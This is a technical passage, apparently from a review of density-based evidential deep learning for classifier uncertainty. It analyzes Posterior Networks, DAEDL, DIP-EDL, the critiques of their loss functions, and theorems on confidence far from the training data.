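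The training loss has the same structure as the Posterior Network's for all three kinds of target, with an entropy weight of at most 10⁻⁵. For real-valued targets, however, the loss is not equivalent to the evidence lower bound even with an entropy weight of 1, because there is no proper uniform prior over the whole real line.

### Fitting the flow before and after joint training

The encoder, decoder and flow train together on this loss, which gives little reward for an accurate density once the evidence is high. Charpentier and colleagues therefore add two stages in which only the flow trains. In the warm-up stage, before joint training, they freeze the encoder and fit the flow to its outputs by maximum likelihood. In the fine-tuning stage, after joint training, they freeze everything except the flow and refit it to the final latent vectors.

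They report that these stages improved the uncertainty estimates for more complex flows and datasets. They skipped both stages on two small regression datasets, one on concrete strength and one on a robot arm. For a dataset of indoor photographs, where the task is to predict each pixel's depth, they started from a pretrained encoder and used only fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning actually fits the final density to the training data's latent vectors. It suits this design well because, in classification, refitting the flow changes the evidence without changing the predicted class. But it cannot spread out training examples that the encoder packed tightly during joint training.

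### An ensemble that adds evidence

Several Natural Posterior Networks can form an ensemble by performing their updates one after another. With m members, the result is

χ_post = (n_prior · χ_prior + n₁χ₁ + … + nₘχₘ) / (n_prior + n₁ + … + nₘ).

The total evidence is the prior evidence plus the evidence from every member, so each member influences the prediction in proportion to its evidence. Suppose one member has evidence of 50 and predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), while another has evidence of 1 and predicts (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). A plain average gives class one a probability of 0.5. The combined update gives it (1 + 45 + 0.1)/54 ≈ 0.85. If no member has any evidence, the prediction returns to the prior.

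Charpentier and colleagues contrast their way of combining models with standard Bayesian averaging, which assumes that exactly one model is correct. Their method allows several members of the ensemble, or none, to be expert on a given input. The ensemble took about five times as long as a single network on CIFAR-10.

Adding the evidence from ensemble members treats their imagined observations as independent, which is hard to justify when the members learn from the same data. If five members each assign evidence of 20, the total is 100. With three classes, the vacuity then falls from 0.13 for one member to 0.03 for the ensemble, even though the amount of training data has not changed.

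The rule also treats disagreement between members as aleatoric uncertainty, whereas an ordinary ensemble would count it as epistemic. If one member assigns all 50 units of its evidence to class one and another assigns all 50 of its own to class two, the combined Dirichlet is Dir(51, 51, 1), the same output as for an input in a well-sampled overlap between the two classes.

### Density-aware evidential deep learning

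Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, removed the density from training. Their method, DAEDL, first trains an evidential network with the kind of loss that Sensoy and colleagues used, then uses the density only when the network makes a prediction.

The first of two changes to the network removes the 1 that earlier designs add to the evidence for each class. With ten classes, evidence of 10 for one and none for the others, the predicted probability is only 11/20 = 0.55, which Yoon and Kim consider too low for a typical training example. They set αₖ = exp(ℓₖ) instead, where ℓₖ is the raw score for class k, so the mean prediction equals the softmax output.

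The second change is spectral normalization, which divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the maximum factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This limits how far apart the encoder can place two similar images, which gives a simple density model a better chance of fitting the latent vectors (called features in this line of work).

After training, Yoon and Kim fit a Gaussian to each class by computing the mean and covariance matrix of its features. The density p(z) is the sum of these Gaussians, weighted by class frequency. This procedure, called Gaussian discriminant analysis, needs no gradient steps. They took the idea from an earlier single-pass method, deep deterministic uncertainty.

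The density does not become a pseudo-count. DAEDL rescales its logarithm to a number s between 0 and 1:

s = (log p(z) − d_min) / (d_max − d_min).

Here d_min and d_max are the lowest and highest log-densities among the training examples. Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. The concentrations are then

αₖ = exp(s · ℓₖ).

With raw scores of (5, 1, 0), an input at the highest training density (s = 1) gets α = (148, 2.7, 1) and a probability of 0.98 for class one. At s = 0.5, α is (12.2, 1.6, 1) and the probability is 0.82. At s = 0, every concentration is 1, whatever the raw scores. Any input with a lower density than every training example therefore gets an exactly flat Dirichlet.

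This cutoff makes the method sensitive to outliers in the training set. Suppose the training log-densities run from 0 to 100. A test image with a log-density of −20 then gets s = 0. If one mislabelled or damaged training image has a log-density of −100, the same test image gets s = 80/200 = 0.4, and its prediction recovers much of its confidence.

DAEDL also has no certainty budget, because the density only scales the raw scores and nothing bounds exp(ℓₖ).

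Yoon and Kim use α₀, the sum of the concentrations, as their epistemic score, but it can be higher for an unfamiliar input than for a familiar one. Lowering s moves every raw score towards zero, which raises the concentration of any class with a negative raw score. Suppose there are ten classes, and a familiar input with s = 1 has a raw score of 2 for one class and −3 for each of the other nine. The network predicts the first class with a probability of 0.94, but α₀ is only 7.8. A completely unfamiliar input, with s = 0, has α₀ = 10 and so appears better supported. The training loss makes this less likely because its penalty pulls the concentrations of the wrong classes towards 1, which corresponds to a raw score of zero. The proof that uncertainty rises as s falls uses the entropy of the mean prediction, which does not have this problem.

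The flexible evidential network that Yoon and Kim published in 2025 keeps the exponential function and spectral normalization but includes no density estimate.

### Density-informed pseudo-counts

Carlotti and colleagues turned to density because of a defect in the evidential loss. The regularization weight sets the target for the evidence, so a sufficiently flexible network can learn the true class probabilities and still assign the same total evidence to every input from the training distribution.

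Their design, Density-Informed Pseudo-count EDL (DIP-EDL), replaces that constant with an estimate of how many training examples lie near x:

α(x) = prior + n · p(x) · P(y | x).

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, p(x) is the density of inputs and P(y | x) is the distribution of labels at x. A small neighbourhood of x contains about n · p(x) examples per unit of volume, and a share P(k | x) of them have label k, so the product is the expected count of label k if the volume is 1. Carlotti and colleagues also prove that the Dirichlet concentrates on the true class probabilities as n grows, if the estimates of p(x) and P(y | x) both converge to the truth.

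The Posterior Network computes its evidence for class c, N_c · p(z | c), by multiplying the number of examples in the class by their density at z. DIP-EDL instead multiplies the density of all examples by the share that belongs to the class. By Bayes' rule, the two products are equal if every estimate is exact and both use the same space, but estimation errors affect them differently.

If two classes have 100 examples each and true densities of 0.02 and 0.01 at some point, the evidence is 2 for class one and 1 for class two. With a flat prior, the prediction favours class one at 3/5 = 0.6. If a Posterior Network overestimates the second density by a factor of four, the evidence becomes 2 and 4, and the prediction switches to class two. If DIP-EDL overestimates the overall density by the same factor, the evidence becomes 8 and 4, and the prediction still correctly favours class one, but with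 too much confidence, at 9/14 ≈ 0.64. A classifier can also make mistakes, but it is trained directly to predict labels.

The Natural Posterior Network already used this second factorization, since its evidence for class k is a budget times p(z) times χₖ. DIP-EDL changes the training and, at least in its definition, uses the density of the inputs instead of the density in the latent space.

Only the MNIST version, whose flow models raw pixels, follows the definition. Carlotti and colleagues used a ten-layer masked autoregressive flow and trained it independently of a small convolutional classifier. They added random noise to make the pixel values continuous, then mapped the bounded values onto the whole real line, since a flow models unbounded variables.

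The CIFAR-10 version instead uses one Gaussian per class over the classifier's 640 features. Carlotti and colleagues did the same with 32 features for LAMOST, a collection of spectra from a Chinese telescope. They treated galaxies and quasars as the in-distribution classes and stars as the OOD inputs. Preprocessing reduced each spectrum from 3,000 values to 806, and the classifier reduced those to the 32 features.

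In both cases, the evidence is based on p(z), not p(x). Carlotti and colleagues attribute the Posterior Network's weaker results to its use of a learned latent representation, but their own method also estimates density in one on CIFAR-10 and LAMOST, which weakens this argument.

The implementation also departs from the formula by standardizing the log-densities. In high dimensions, log-densities can fall below −1,000, and a computer rounds the corresponding densities to zero. Carlotti and colleagues therefore subtract the training set's average log-density and divide by the standard deviation before converting the result to evidence. A training image with an average log-density gets evidence of n, which is 40,000 for CIFAR-10. The evidence falls to 10, equal to the ten-class prior, only when the log-density is about 8.3 standard deviations below average.

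This step keeps inputs in the same order of density but shrinks the differences between them. The log-density of samples from a 640-dimensional Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 18. A difference of one standard deviation is a density ratio of roughly 60 million, which the rescaling reduces to 2.7. The rescaled function no longer integrates to 1, and the total evidence is no longer n.

### Joint or separate training

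Joint training lets the encoder and the density adapt to each other, while separate training fits the density directly to the data and doesn't change the classifier's accuracy.

Training an encoder only to classify does not ensure that a density model can use its features. DAEDL and the CIFAR-10 version of DIP-EDL use spectral normalization to make the features more regular. Carlotti and colleagues found that the random crops, flips and rotations used to train the classifier made the density estimates worse, so they fitted the Gaussians using unaltered images.

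Fitting a Gaussian to each class takes many examples when the features have many dimensions. A covariance matrix estimated for 640 features is invertible only if the class has more than 640 examples. The CIFAR-10 training set provides about 4,000 per class, but the same split of CIFAR-100 would leave only 400, so the density would need a simpler covariance matrix, fewer features or regularization.

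| Design | Where the density lives | How many densities | How it is trained | What scales it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | Latent space, six dimensions by default | One flow per class | Jointly with the encoder | Number of training examples in the class |
| Natural Posterior Network | Latent space, 4 to 32 dimensions | One flow | Jointly with the encoder and decoder; on most datasets also alone, before and after | A budget that usually grows with the latent dimension |
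| DAEDL | Features of a trained evidential network | One mixture, with a Gaussian per class | After the network, on frozen features | Lowest and highest training log-densities; the result multiplies the raw scores |
| DIP-EDL | Pixels for MNIST; classifier features for CIFAR-10 and LAMOST | One flow for MNIST; otherwise one mixture, with a Gaussian per class | Separately from the classifier | Number of training examples, after standardizing the log-density |

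## Does the evidence measure how much the model has seen?

If evidence is a pseudo-count, then evidence of 50 for a class should give the same support as 50 observed labels of that class. A density-based head does not ensure this on its own, because its evidence depends on the scale of the latent space, which the data do not determine. The training loss also pulls the evidence at every training input towards a constant that does not depend on the size of the training set.

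### A density becomes a count only with a volume

The product N · p(z) is an expected number of training examples per unit of volume, so we must multiply it by the volume of a small neighbourhood around z to get a count. The Posterior Network and its successors leave out the volume, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. In 16 dimensions, the neighbourhood is then a hypercube with sides one unit long, but the data don't determine the unit of length.

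Suppose we halve every latent coordinate of a trained Natural Posterior Network and double the decoder's weights to compensate. The decoder outputs the same class probabilities, and every point keeps the same neighbours. But the training examples now fill a volume 2^H times smaller, where H is the number of latent dimensions, so their density is 2^H times higher. In a ten-class problem with H = 16, density rises by a factor of 65,536. An input's evidence can then go from 0.5 to 32,768, and its vacuity from 0.95 to 0.0003, although the training images are the same.

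The Posterior Network applies batch normalization to its latent vectors, which sets the overall scale by convention, giving each coordinate a standard deviation of about 1. This does not produce sensible counts in higher dimensions. A standard Gaussian in H = 16 dimensions has a peak density of (2π)⁻⁸, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁷, so 5,000 training examples give evidence of about 0.002 at the centre of the data.

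This is roughly the right count for a hypercube with sides of 1. A cube that size at the centre would contain an average of about 0.001 examples out of the 5,000, because nearly every example lies outside it in at least one of the 16 coordinates. A cube with sides of 4 would contain about 2,400. Both cubes are reasonable definitions of "near the centre", but their counts differ by a factor of about two million.

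The problem is worse for a density on raw pixels. Storing the 784 pixels of an MNIST image on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the density by 255⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁷. This change of units adds the same constant to every log-density. In DIP-EDL, Carlotti and colleagues remove that constant by standardizing the log-densities, but the standardized values are not counts of neighbours either.

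### Budgets that grow with the latent dimension

The Natural Posterior Network replaces the number of training examples with a certainty budget that compensates for the low densities in high-dimensional spaces. Charpentier and colleagues search over three formulas for this budget. The table gives each formula and, in brackets, the average evidence it would produce if the latent vectors followed a standard Gaussian.

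| Budget | H = 4 | H = 16 | H = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(H/2) | 7.4 (0.05) | 2,981 (0.000005) | 8.9 million (2 × 10⁻¹¹) |
| e^H | 55 (0.35) | 8.9 million (0.014) | 7.9 × 10¹³ (0.0002) |
| (4π)^(H/2) | 158 (1) | 622 million (1) | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ (1) |

The last formula gives an average of exactly 1 for every dimension H. Averaging the density p(z) over points drawn from p means integrating p(z)². For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, p(z)² is e^(−z²)/(2π), which integrates to √π/(2π) = 1/√(4π). The H coordinates of a standard Gaussian are independent, so the average density in H dimensions is (4π)^(−H/2), and multiplying by (4π)^(H/2) gives 1.

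Even with this budget, evidence in a standard Gaussian latent space would average only 1. The flat prior for ten classes counts as ten observations, so vacuity would still be 0.91 at that average. Evidence would also vary widely across the space. In 16 dimensions, it would be 256 at the centre but only about 0.12 at the median training point. A confident classifier therefore needs a latent distribution much more concentrated than a standard Gaussian, whichever of the three budgets it uses.

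Training can produce that concentration. Charpentier and colleagues also tried a constant budget of 1, under which a standard Gaussian in 16 dimensions would have average evidence of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, making every prediction practically uniform. Yet on MNIST this model's predicted probabilities were nearly as accurate as those of the best model in the comparison, so the encoder and flow must have raised the density at the training points by many orders of magnitude. In 16 dimensions, shrinking a standard Gaussian by a factor of only 4.7 in every direction would raise its average evidence to about 100.

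Charpentier and colleagues conclude that budgets that grow with H are more stable and do better in higher dimensions. Their MNIST results support this only in part. With four latent dimensions and 16 radial layers, accuracy was 77% for a budget of 1, between 80% and 97% for the three growing budgets, and 99% for a budget equal to the number of training examples. With 32 dimensions, all five budgets reached about 99.4% accuracy, but the two smaller budgets, 1 and the number of training examples, detected OOD inputs better. Their AUPRs against Japanese characters were 96.0 and 94.1, compared with 91.0, 83.1 and 84.2 for the growing budgets.

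None of the three formulas contains N, the number of training examples. If two Natural Posterior Networks have the same latent density and budget, they assign the same evidence to an input whether they were trained on a thousand images or a million. The evidence can still rank inputs by familiarity, but its total no longer depends on N.

### The evidence that minimizes the loss

The original Posterior Network multiplies its densities by the number of training examples, which connects its evidence to the amount of training data. Its training loss, expected cross-entropy minus λ times the entropy of the Dirichlet, works against this connection. We can see why by asking what a head would output if it could choose any distribution.

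Take an input x whose true class probabilities are η₁ to η_K, and let q be the distribution over class probabilities p that the head outputs. Averaged over the labels that x could receive, the loss is

E_q[−Σₖ ηₖ log pₖ] − λ · entropy(q).

The entropy of q is the average of −log q(p), so both terms fit under one average:

λ · E_q[log q(p) − log ∏ₖ pₖ^(ηₖ/λ)].

Apart from a normalizing constant, the product ∏ₖ pₖ^(ηₖ/λ) is the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + ηₖ/λ. The expression is therefore λ times the KL divergence from q to that Dirichlet, plus a constant. KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so the unique minimizer is

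αₖ = 1 + P(k | x)/λ.

The class probabilities sum to 1, so the total evidence is 1/λ at every input, regardless of the number of training examples. With the default λ = 10⁻⁵, it is 100,000. If the true probabilities at some input are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the best output is Dir(70001, 20001, 10001), and the standard deviation of the first probability is 0.0014. Estimating that probability from 100 labels would give a standard error of 0.046, more than 30 times larger.

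Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved a more general form of this result that also covers regression and counts. They also showed that the Posterior Network's loss is equivalent to the in-distribution part of the reverse-KL Prior Network loss.

In 2026, Carlotti and colleagues restated the result as Theorem 2.15 of their DIP-EDL paper: given a flexible enough network, the expected loss is lowest at the prior plus P(y | x)/λ. For ten classes and λ = 10⁻⁵, vacuity is then about 0.0001 at every input.

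The loss favours the same near-certainty on a small training set as it does with unlimited data. This is more serious than the problem critics often raise, which is that epistemic uncertainty doesn't vanish with unlimited data. At the Posterior Network's default setting, the uncertainty left over is tiny. Liu and colleagues show that for large α₀ the mutual information is approximately (K − 1)/(2α₀), which is 0.000045 with ten classes and evidence of 100,000.

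### What the fixed integral changes

The derivation assumes that the head's evidence can take any value at each input. This doesn't hold for a density-based head, whose evidence must integrate to the certainty budget. If the encoder is fixed and the budget is N, the number of training examples, the evidence behaves largely as a count should. For the same density, it is proportional to the size of the training set, so a tenth of the data gives a tenth of the evidence at every input. The scale of the evidence is still arbitrary.

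Joint training weakens this link because the encoder can change the volume that the data occupy. Consider a Posterior Network with six latent dimensions and ten classes of 5,000 examples each. For evidence to be 100,000 throughout the region that holds one class, the region's volume can be at most 5,000/100,000 = 0.05, the volume of a hypercube with sides of about 0.61. Ten such clusters can still satisfy batch normalization if they lie far enough apart. The budget therefore does not prevent the network from coming close to the target that λ sets, although a smooth flow can only approximate a density that is constant inside a cube and zero outside.

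With 500 examples per class, the permitted volume is ten times smaller, but the sides of the cube shrink only from 0.61 to 0.41. In 16 dimensions, the encoder could offset a 90% cut in data by making each cluster 13% narrower, and nothing in the training loss discourages this.

However, once the evidence is high, increasing it further lowers the loss very little, so a network whose training stops early may end up far below the target. Its final evidence therefore also depends on the learning rate and the stopping rule.

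Packing the examples tightly can also leave surplus evidence, because the evidence for a class must integrate to exactly its budget. If a class with 5,000 examples occupies a volume of 0.01, the target evidence of 100,000 throughout that volume uses only 1,000 of the class's budget of 5,000. The remaining 4,000 must either raise the evidence at the training points above the target or go where the class has no examples. The loss is computed only on training inputs, so it does not penalize evidence in empty parts of the latent space.

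When the Natural Posterior Network refits its flow after joint training, λ affects the final evidence only indirectly, through the latent vectors the encoder learned under the loss. Charpentier and colleagues also included λ = 0 in their search. This setting removes the entropy term, so more evidence for a correct prediction always lowers the loss, and only the density limits that evidence.

### What the critics proved

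In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (2022), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proposed two requirements for a learned distribution over class probabilities. Its uncertainty should fall, on average, as the training set grows, and the distribution should shrink to a single point with unlimited data. They argued that no choice of λ in the Posterior Network's loss satisfies both requirements.

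They argue that at λ = 0 the best output is a single point from the start, so uncertainty cannot fall with more data. Uncertainty also fails to fall with more data if λ is positive but too small. If λ is too large, the distribution never shrinks to a point.

Shen and colleagues found errors in the proofs of the second and third parts. Both proofs treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated at a single point as zero, but for a continuous distribution it is minus infinity. They report that with this corrected, the third part fails and the second holds in a stronger form, in which the best output keeps a fixed width for every positive λ.

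The loss is equivalent to a KL divergence for any architecture, including a Posterior Network's density-based head, so training always pulls the output towards a Dirichlet with evidence of 1/λ. Concluding that the evidence equals 1/λ also requires assuming that the network can reach this target. Shen and colleagues state this assumption, but their theorem does not account for the fixed integral of a Posterior Network's density.

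They also ran experiments, mainly on four methods, including the Posterior Network and the Natural Posterior Network. In one, they trained evidential models on samples of increasing size and measured the mutual information on held-out data. Accuracy improved with more data, while the mutual information stayed almost constant. The theorem predicts this for an unrestricted head. For a density-based head, the result would be consistent with an encoder that offsets the size of the dataset, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it did not measure latent volumes.

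In another experiment, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ. This follows from the minimizer of the loss. Suppose an input belongs to one of ten classes with certainty. At λ = 0.1, the best output is a Dirichlet with parameter 11 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others. The predicted probability of the correct class is then only 0.55, which implies noise that the data do not contain. At λ = 10⁻⁵, the predicted probability is 0.9999, and this particular distortion almost disappears.

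In a second paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman examine whether a better loss could solve the problem. A loss is a proper scoring rule if reporting the truth minimizes its expected value. Cross-entropy has this property for class probabilities, but they argue that practically no second-order loss has it for distributions over class probabilities.

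Suppose one box contains only fair coins, while in another, half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. If we toss each coin once, both boxes produce heads half the time. But the correct distribution over a coin's chance of heads is a narrow peak at 0.5 for the first box and an even split between 0 and 1 for the second. A loss that uses one label per input depends on the box only through the average chance of heads, so it cannot favour the correct distribution in both cases.

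Shen and colleagues object that this argument doesn't apply to every network, because a network can also learn from a target distribution that someone specifies directly. To create such a target, they train several classifiers on random subsets of the data, then fit one evidential network to the spread of the classifiers' predictions. They report that its uncertainty behaves as epistemic uncertainty should, though the method requires training all the extra classifiers. The argument still applies to the Posterior Network, because its loss takes only the predicted Dirichlet and a single label.

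In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose a standard for judging the width of an evidential model's distribution. If we drew many training sets of size N from the same source and trained an ordinary classifier on each, the classifiers' predictions at x would form what they call the reference distribution. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on the particular training set. They argue that an evidential model should reproduce this distribution, but they do not present it as the one true measure of epistemic uncertainty, since it also depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimizer.

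One of the three results they proved concerns losses, such as ordinary cross-entropy, that compare only the mean of the Dirichlet with the label and so leave its width undetermined. This result does not apply to either posterior network, because both average the loss over the Dirichlet.

Their result for losses of that kind does apply if λ is zero and the network is flexible enough. The loss is then minimized by a distribution concentrated at a single point, even though any finite training set should leave some uncertainty. This is the collapse that Bengs and colleagues identified, extended from classification to regression and counts. A finite budget and a density of bounded height prevent complete collapse, but the model can still move toward it as the encoder packs the examples together.

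The remaining theorem, which covers positive λ, shows that for any source of data, there is some value of λ and some input at which the evidential distribution differs from the reference distribution. It leaves open whether a well-chosen λ could come close. The proof shows that choosing λ amounts to fixing the total uncertainty summed over the training points, which Jürgens and colleagues call an uncertainty budget. If λ is small enough, this budget is less than the reference distribution would require. The uncertainty budget is different from the certainty budget, which is an integral over the latent space.

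Jürgens and colleagues showed the mismatch in a simulation. They drew inputs x uniformly between 0 and 0.5 and labeled each one 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). They trained small networks on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and built the reference distribution from 100 resampled training sets. Without an entropy term, the evidential network's 95% band was extremely narrow. Adding the term with weight λ = 0.01 widened the band, but it still differed substantially from the reference band, most of all for inputs above 0.5, where there were no training data. Changing λ between 0 and 0.5 did not remove the gap.

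The minimizer partly explains this result. At λ = 0.01 the favoured evidence is 100, whether the network has 100 training examples or 1,000, while the reference distribution should narrow as the training set grows. The networks in this simulation had two unrestricted outputs and no density, so the result is good evidence about the loss, which posterior networks also use, but little evidence about how a density would behave above 0.5.

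### The Bayesian replies

Liu and colleagues accept that the uncertainty does not vanish but still defend a Bayesian interpretation. They start from a tempered Bayesian update, in which one observed label adds τ to the concentration of its class instead of 1, so τ controls the weight of the data relative to the prior. They treat the output of an evidential network as such an update, except that the network sets both the total evidence and each class's share of it. They show that the usual losses follow from approximating a tempered posterior, with τ = 1/λ.

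They also argue that vacuity measures distributional uncertainty, the width of the Dirichlet for one particular input. A full Bayesian treatment would include uncertainty about the network's weights, which more data should remove, but evidential networks leave it out because they use a single set of weights. When the evidence is large, mutual information is approximately (K − 1)/(2α₀), which is proportional to vacuity and so supports this interpretation.

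This answers the objection that the method has no coherent Bayesian interpretation, but it does not show that the counts are right. Tempered updating is well defined for any τ, and nothing in the theory requires λ = 1, the value at which each label counts once.

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, try to limit the evidence instead. They point out that the penalty of Sensoy and colleagues applies only to the wrong classes, so the evidence for the correct class can grow without limit. They treat the class probabilities as a hidden variable and derive the loss from the evidence lower bound. The resulting penalty measures how far the whole Dirichlet is from the prior, so it restrains the evidence for every class. They also derive a bound on the error on new data and find that adding 1 to the evidence minimizes this bound, which gives the conventional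 prior a justification it previously lacked.

In addition, they replace the last linear layer with one that compares the direction of the feature vector with a learned prototype for each class:

eₖ = softplus(γ · (cos(x̂, rₖ) − m)).

Here x̂ is the feature vector, rₖ is the prototype, γ is the scale, and m is the margin. Softplus is a smooth function that turns any number into a positive one. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so for positive γ no class can receive more evidence than softplus(γ · (1 − m)). With γ = 20 and m = 0.5, for example, the limit is about 10.

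Both changes address excessive evidence, but neither ties the amount to the number of training examples. The designer chooses the penalty's weight, much like λ. The cap applies to each input separately and does not limit the total evidence over a region, whereas a density does. A cosine also ignores the length of the feature vector, so two inputs whose feature vectors point in the same direction get the same evidence, even if one vector is a thousand times longer.

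### Ranking inputs without counting

Detecting OOD inputs requires only that unfamiliar inputs get less evidence than familiar ones, so the evidence need not be a correct count. Multiplying all the evidence by 65,536, or applying any other strictly increasing function to it, leaves the order unchanged. Jürgens and colleagues suggest this is probably why evidential methods can detect OOD inputs well despite the theoretical objections. They suspect that the scores work as density estimates in feature space, but consider the question open.

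Carlotti and colleagues tested this directly by removing the number of training examples from their evidence formula. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 0.900 with and without it, because removing it reduced the evidence for every input by the same factor and left their ranking unchanged. But the Brier score, which measures the error of the in-distribution probabilities, rose from 0.10 to 0.77, close to the 0.90 of a uniform guess among ten classes. The remaining evidence was so small relative to the prior that the

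 predictions moved toward uniform.

Shen and colleagues draw a less favourable conclusion from similar observations. They compare evidential networks to energy-based detectors, which train a classifier so that the sum of its exponentiated scores is large for familiar inputs and small for unfamiliar ones. In evidential networks, the total concentration α₀ has the same role, and its target for training inputs is near 1/λ. In their tests on CIFAR-10, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 always improved OOD detection. Tuning for detection therefore favours larger evidence values, which are further from a literal count.

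They also replaced the Dirichlet loss with a squared error between log α and the log of a fixed target, and detection remained about as good. On two-dimensional toy data, detection depended on whether the method had a density estimate or OOD training examples. A network with neither could not tell the training region from its surroundings under either loss. For the Posterior Network, this means that the useful signal comes from the density, and the Dirichlet is a convenient way to report it.

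The absolute size of the evidence still matters when it is used in a further calculation. A rule that rejects every input with a vacuity above 0.5 depends on the latent scale, so it needs calibration on held-out data for each trained model. An ensemble of Natural Posterior Networks is more sensitive to this scale, because it weights its members by their evidence. If two members have 16-dimensional latent spaces that differ only by a factor of two in scale, and both use the same budget, the member with the smaller scale gets 65,536 times the weight of the other.

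## What is proved about inputs far from the training data?

A theorem describes how much evidence the network assigns to inputs extremely far from the training data. As an input x is multiplied by a factor δ that grows without bound, the points δx trace a ray from the origin. Charpentier and colleagues rescale the inputs of their Natural Posterior Network to have mean zero, so the ray leads away from the centre of the training data. Under conditions on the encoder and the density, the evidence falls to zero along almost every such ray, whereas an ordinary classifier becomes more confident.

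### Why ordinary classifiers grow more confident

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU classifier's confidence towards 1. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average and max pooling, and ReLU and leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. The layer before the softmax must be linear.

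All these networks are piecewise affine, meaning that within each of finitely many regions of the input space, the network multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. A network with one input, two hidden units and output max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 1) shows why. Below x = 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on, and the output is x. Above 1, both are on, and the output is x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x.

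With two hidden layers, the output is

f(x) = W₃Σ₂(W₂Σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

The W are weight matrices and the b are offset vectors. Each Σ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. As long as no unit switches, the Σ are constant and the expression simplifies to Vx + a, with V = W₃Σ₂W₂Σ₁W₁. A network with 100 hidden units has at most 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Within a region, each unit stays on or off as long as x satisfies a linear inequality. The region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces and so is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points lies inside it.

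A ray that leaves a region cannot return to it, because each region is convex and so contains the segment between any two of its points. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually reach one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the score of class k at δx is δ(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of V. This is a straight line in δ with slope vₖ · x and offset aₖ. Once δ is large enough, the class with the largest slope has the highest score, and its lead grows linearly with δ. Suppose three classes have slopes of 1, 0.5 and −1 and offsets of 0, 2 and 0.

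| δ | Scores | Probability of class one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2.5, −1 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 4, 4, −4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10, 7, −10 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 20, 12, −20 | 0.9997 |

The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest slope, so Hein and colleagues assume that no V has two identical rows. Two different rows can still give the same slope, but only for inputs on a hyperplane, which has zero volume, so the theorem holds for almost every input. Dividing the scores by a constant temperature, a common way to make a classifier less confident, doesn't change the result, because the margin still grows without limit.

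To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then trained networks to be uncertain on noise images and on the worst-case images near them. This raised the median factor to 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST and 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but it stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Training can push the overconfident region further out, but removing it requires changing the architecture.

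The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover images with pixels between 0 and 1. But when Hein and colleagues moved the scaled noise back into that range, the ordinarily trained networks were more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

They also proved the opposite result for radial basis function networks, whose class scores are weighted sums of Gaussian-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every example, all the bumps approach zero and the class probabilities become nearly equal. Their bound gives an explicit distance at which this happens. Suppose there are ten classes, each bump has the form exp(−r²) at distance r, and the absolute differences between any two classes' weights sum to at most 10. Then every class probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 once the input is at least 2.2 from every training example. Hein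 and colleagues called proving a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

### The theorem for the Natural Posterior Network

Charpentier and colleagues obtain such a result by putting a density behind a ReLU encoder. Write the encoder as f(x) = Vx + a, with a separate V and a for each region. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the rows of every V are linearly independent, so that no row is a weighted sum of the others, and that the density p(z) has bounded derivatives. Then, for almost every x,

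p(f(δx)) → 0 as δ → ∞.

The evidence n is this density multiplied by a constant certainty budget, so it tends to zero too.

In the proof, the ray δx eventually stays in one region, as it does for a classifier. From there on, its latent vector z = δVx + a moves along a straight half-line.

The next step is to show that z moves infinitely far away. Its length is at least δ‖Vx‖ − ‖a‖, which grows without bound unless Vx = 0. Charpentier and colleagues state that independent rows rule out Vx = 0 for every non-zero x, but this is wrong whenever the encoder reduces the number of dimensions. For example, if V has independent rows and maps 784 pixel values to 16 latent coordinates, it sends a 768-dimensional subspace of inputs to zero. This error does not affect the theorem, because that subspace has zero volume in 784 dimensions and the theorem only covers almost every x.

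It remains to show that the density vanishes as z moves away. How hard this is depends on the density.

### Gaussian mixtures and radial flows

The last step is easy for the densities these models use most, and Charpentier and colleagues prove it in a separate lemma. A Gaussian mixture has finitely many components, each of which tends to zero as z goes to infinity in any direction, so their weighted sum does too.

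In a radial flow, a layer with parameters a and b shifts a point at distance r from its centre by |b| · r/(a + r), which is less than |b|. A distant point therefore stays distant, and the Gaussian density at the shifted point tends to zero as r grows. The determinant that multiplies this density is a product of two factors that both approach 1. The published lemma divides by one of them instead of multiplying by it, but the limit is the same. The argument extends to a stack of layers, since finitely many bounded shifts add up to a bounded shift.

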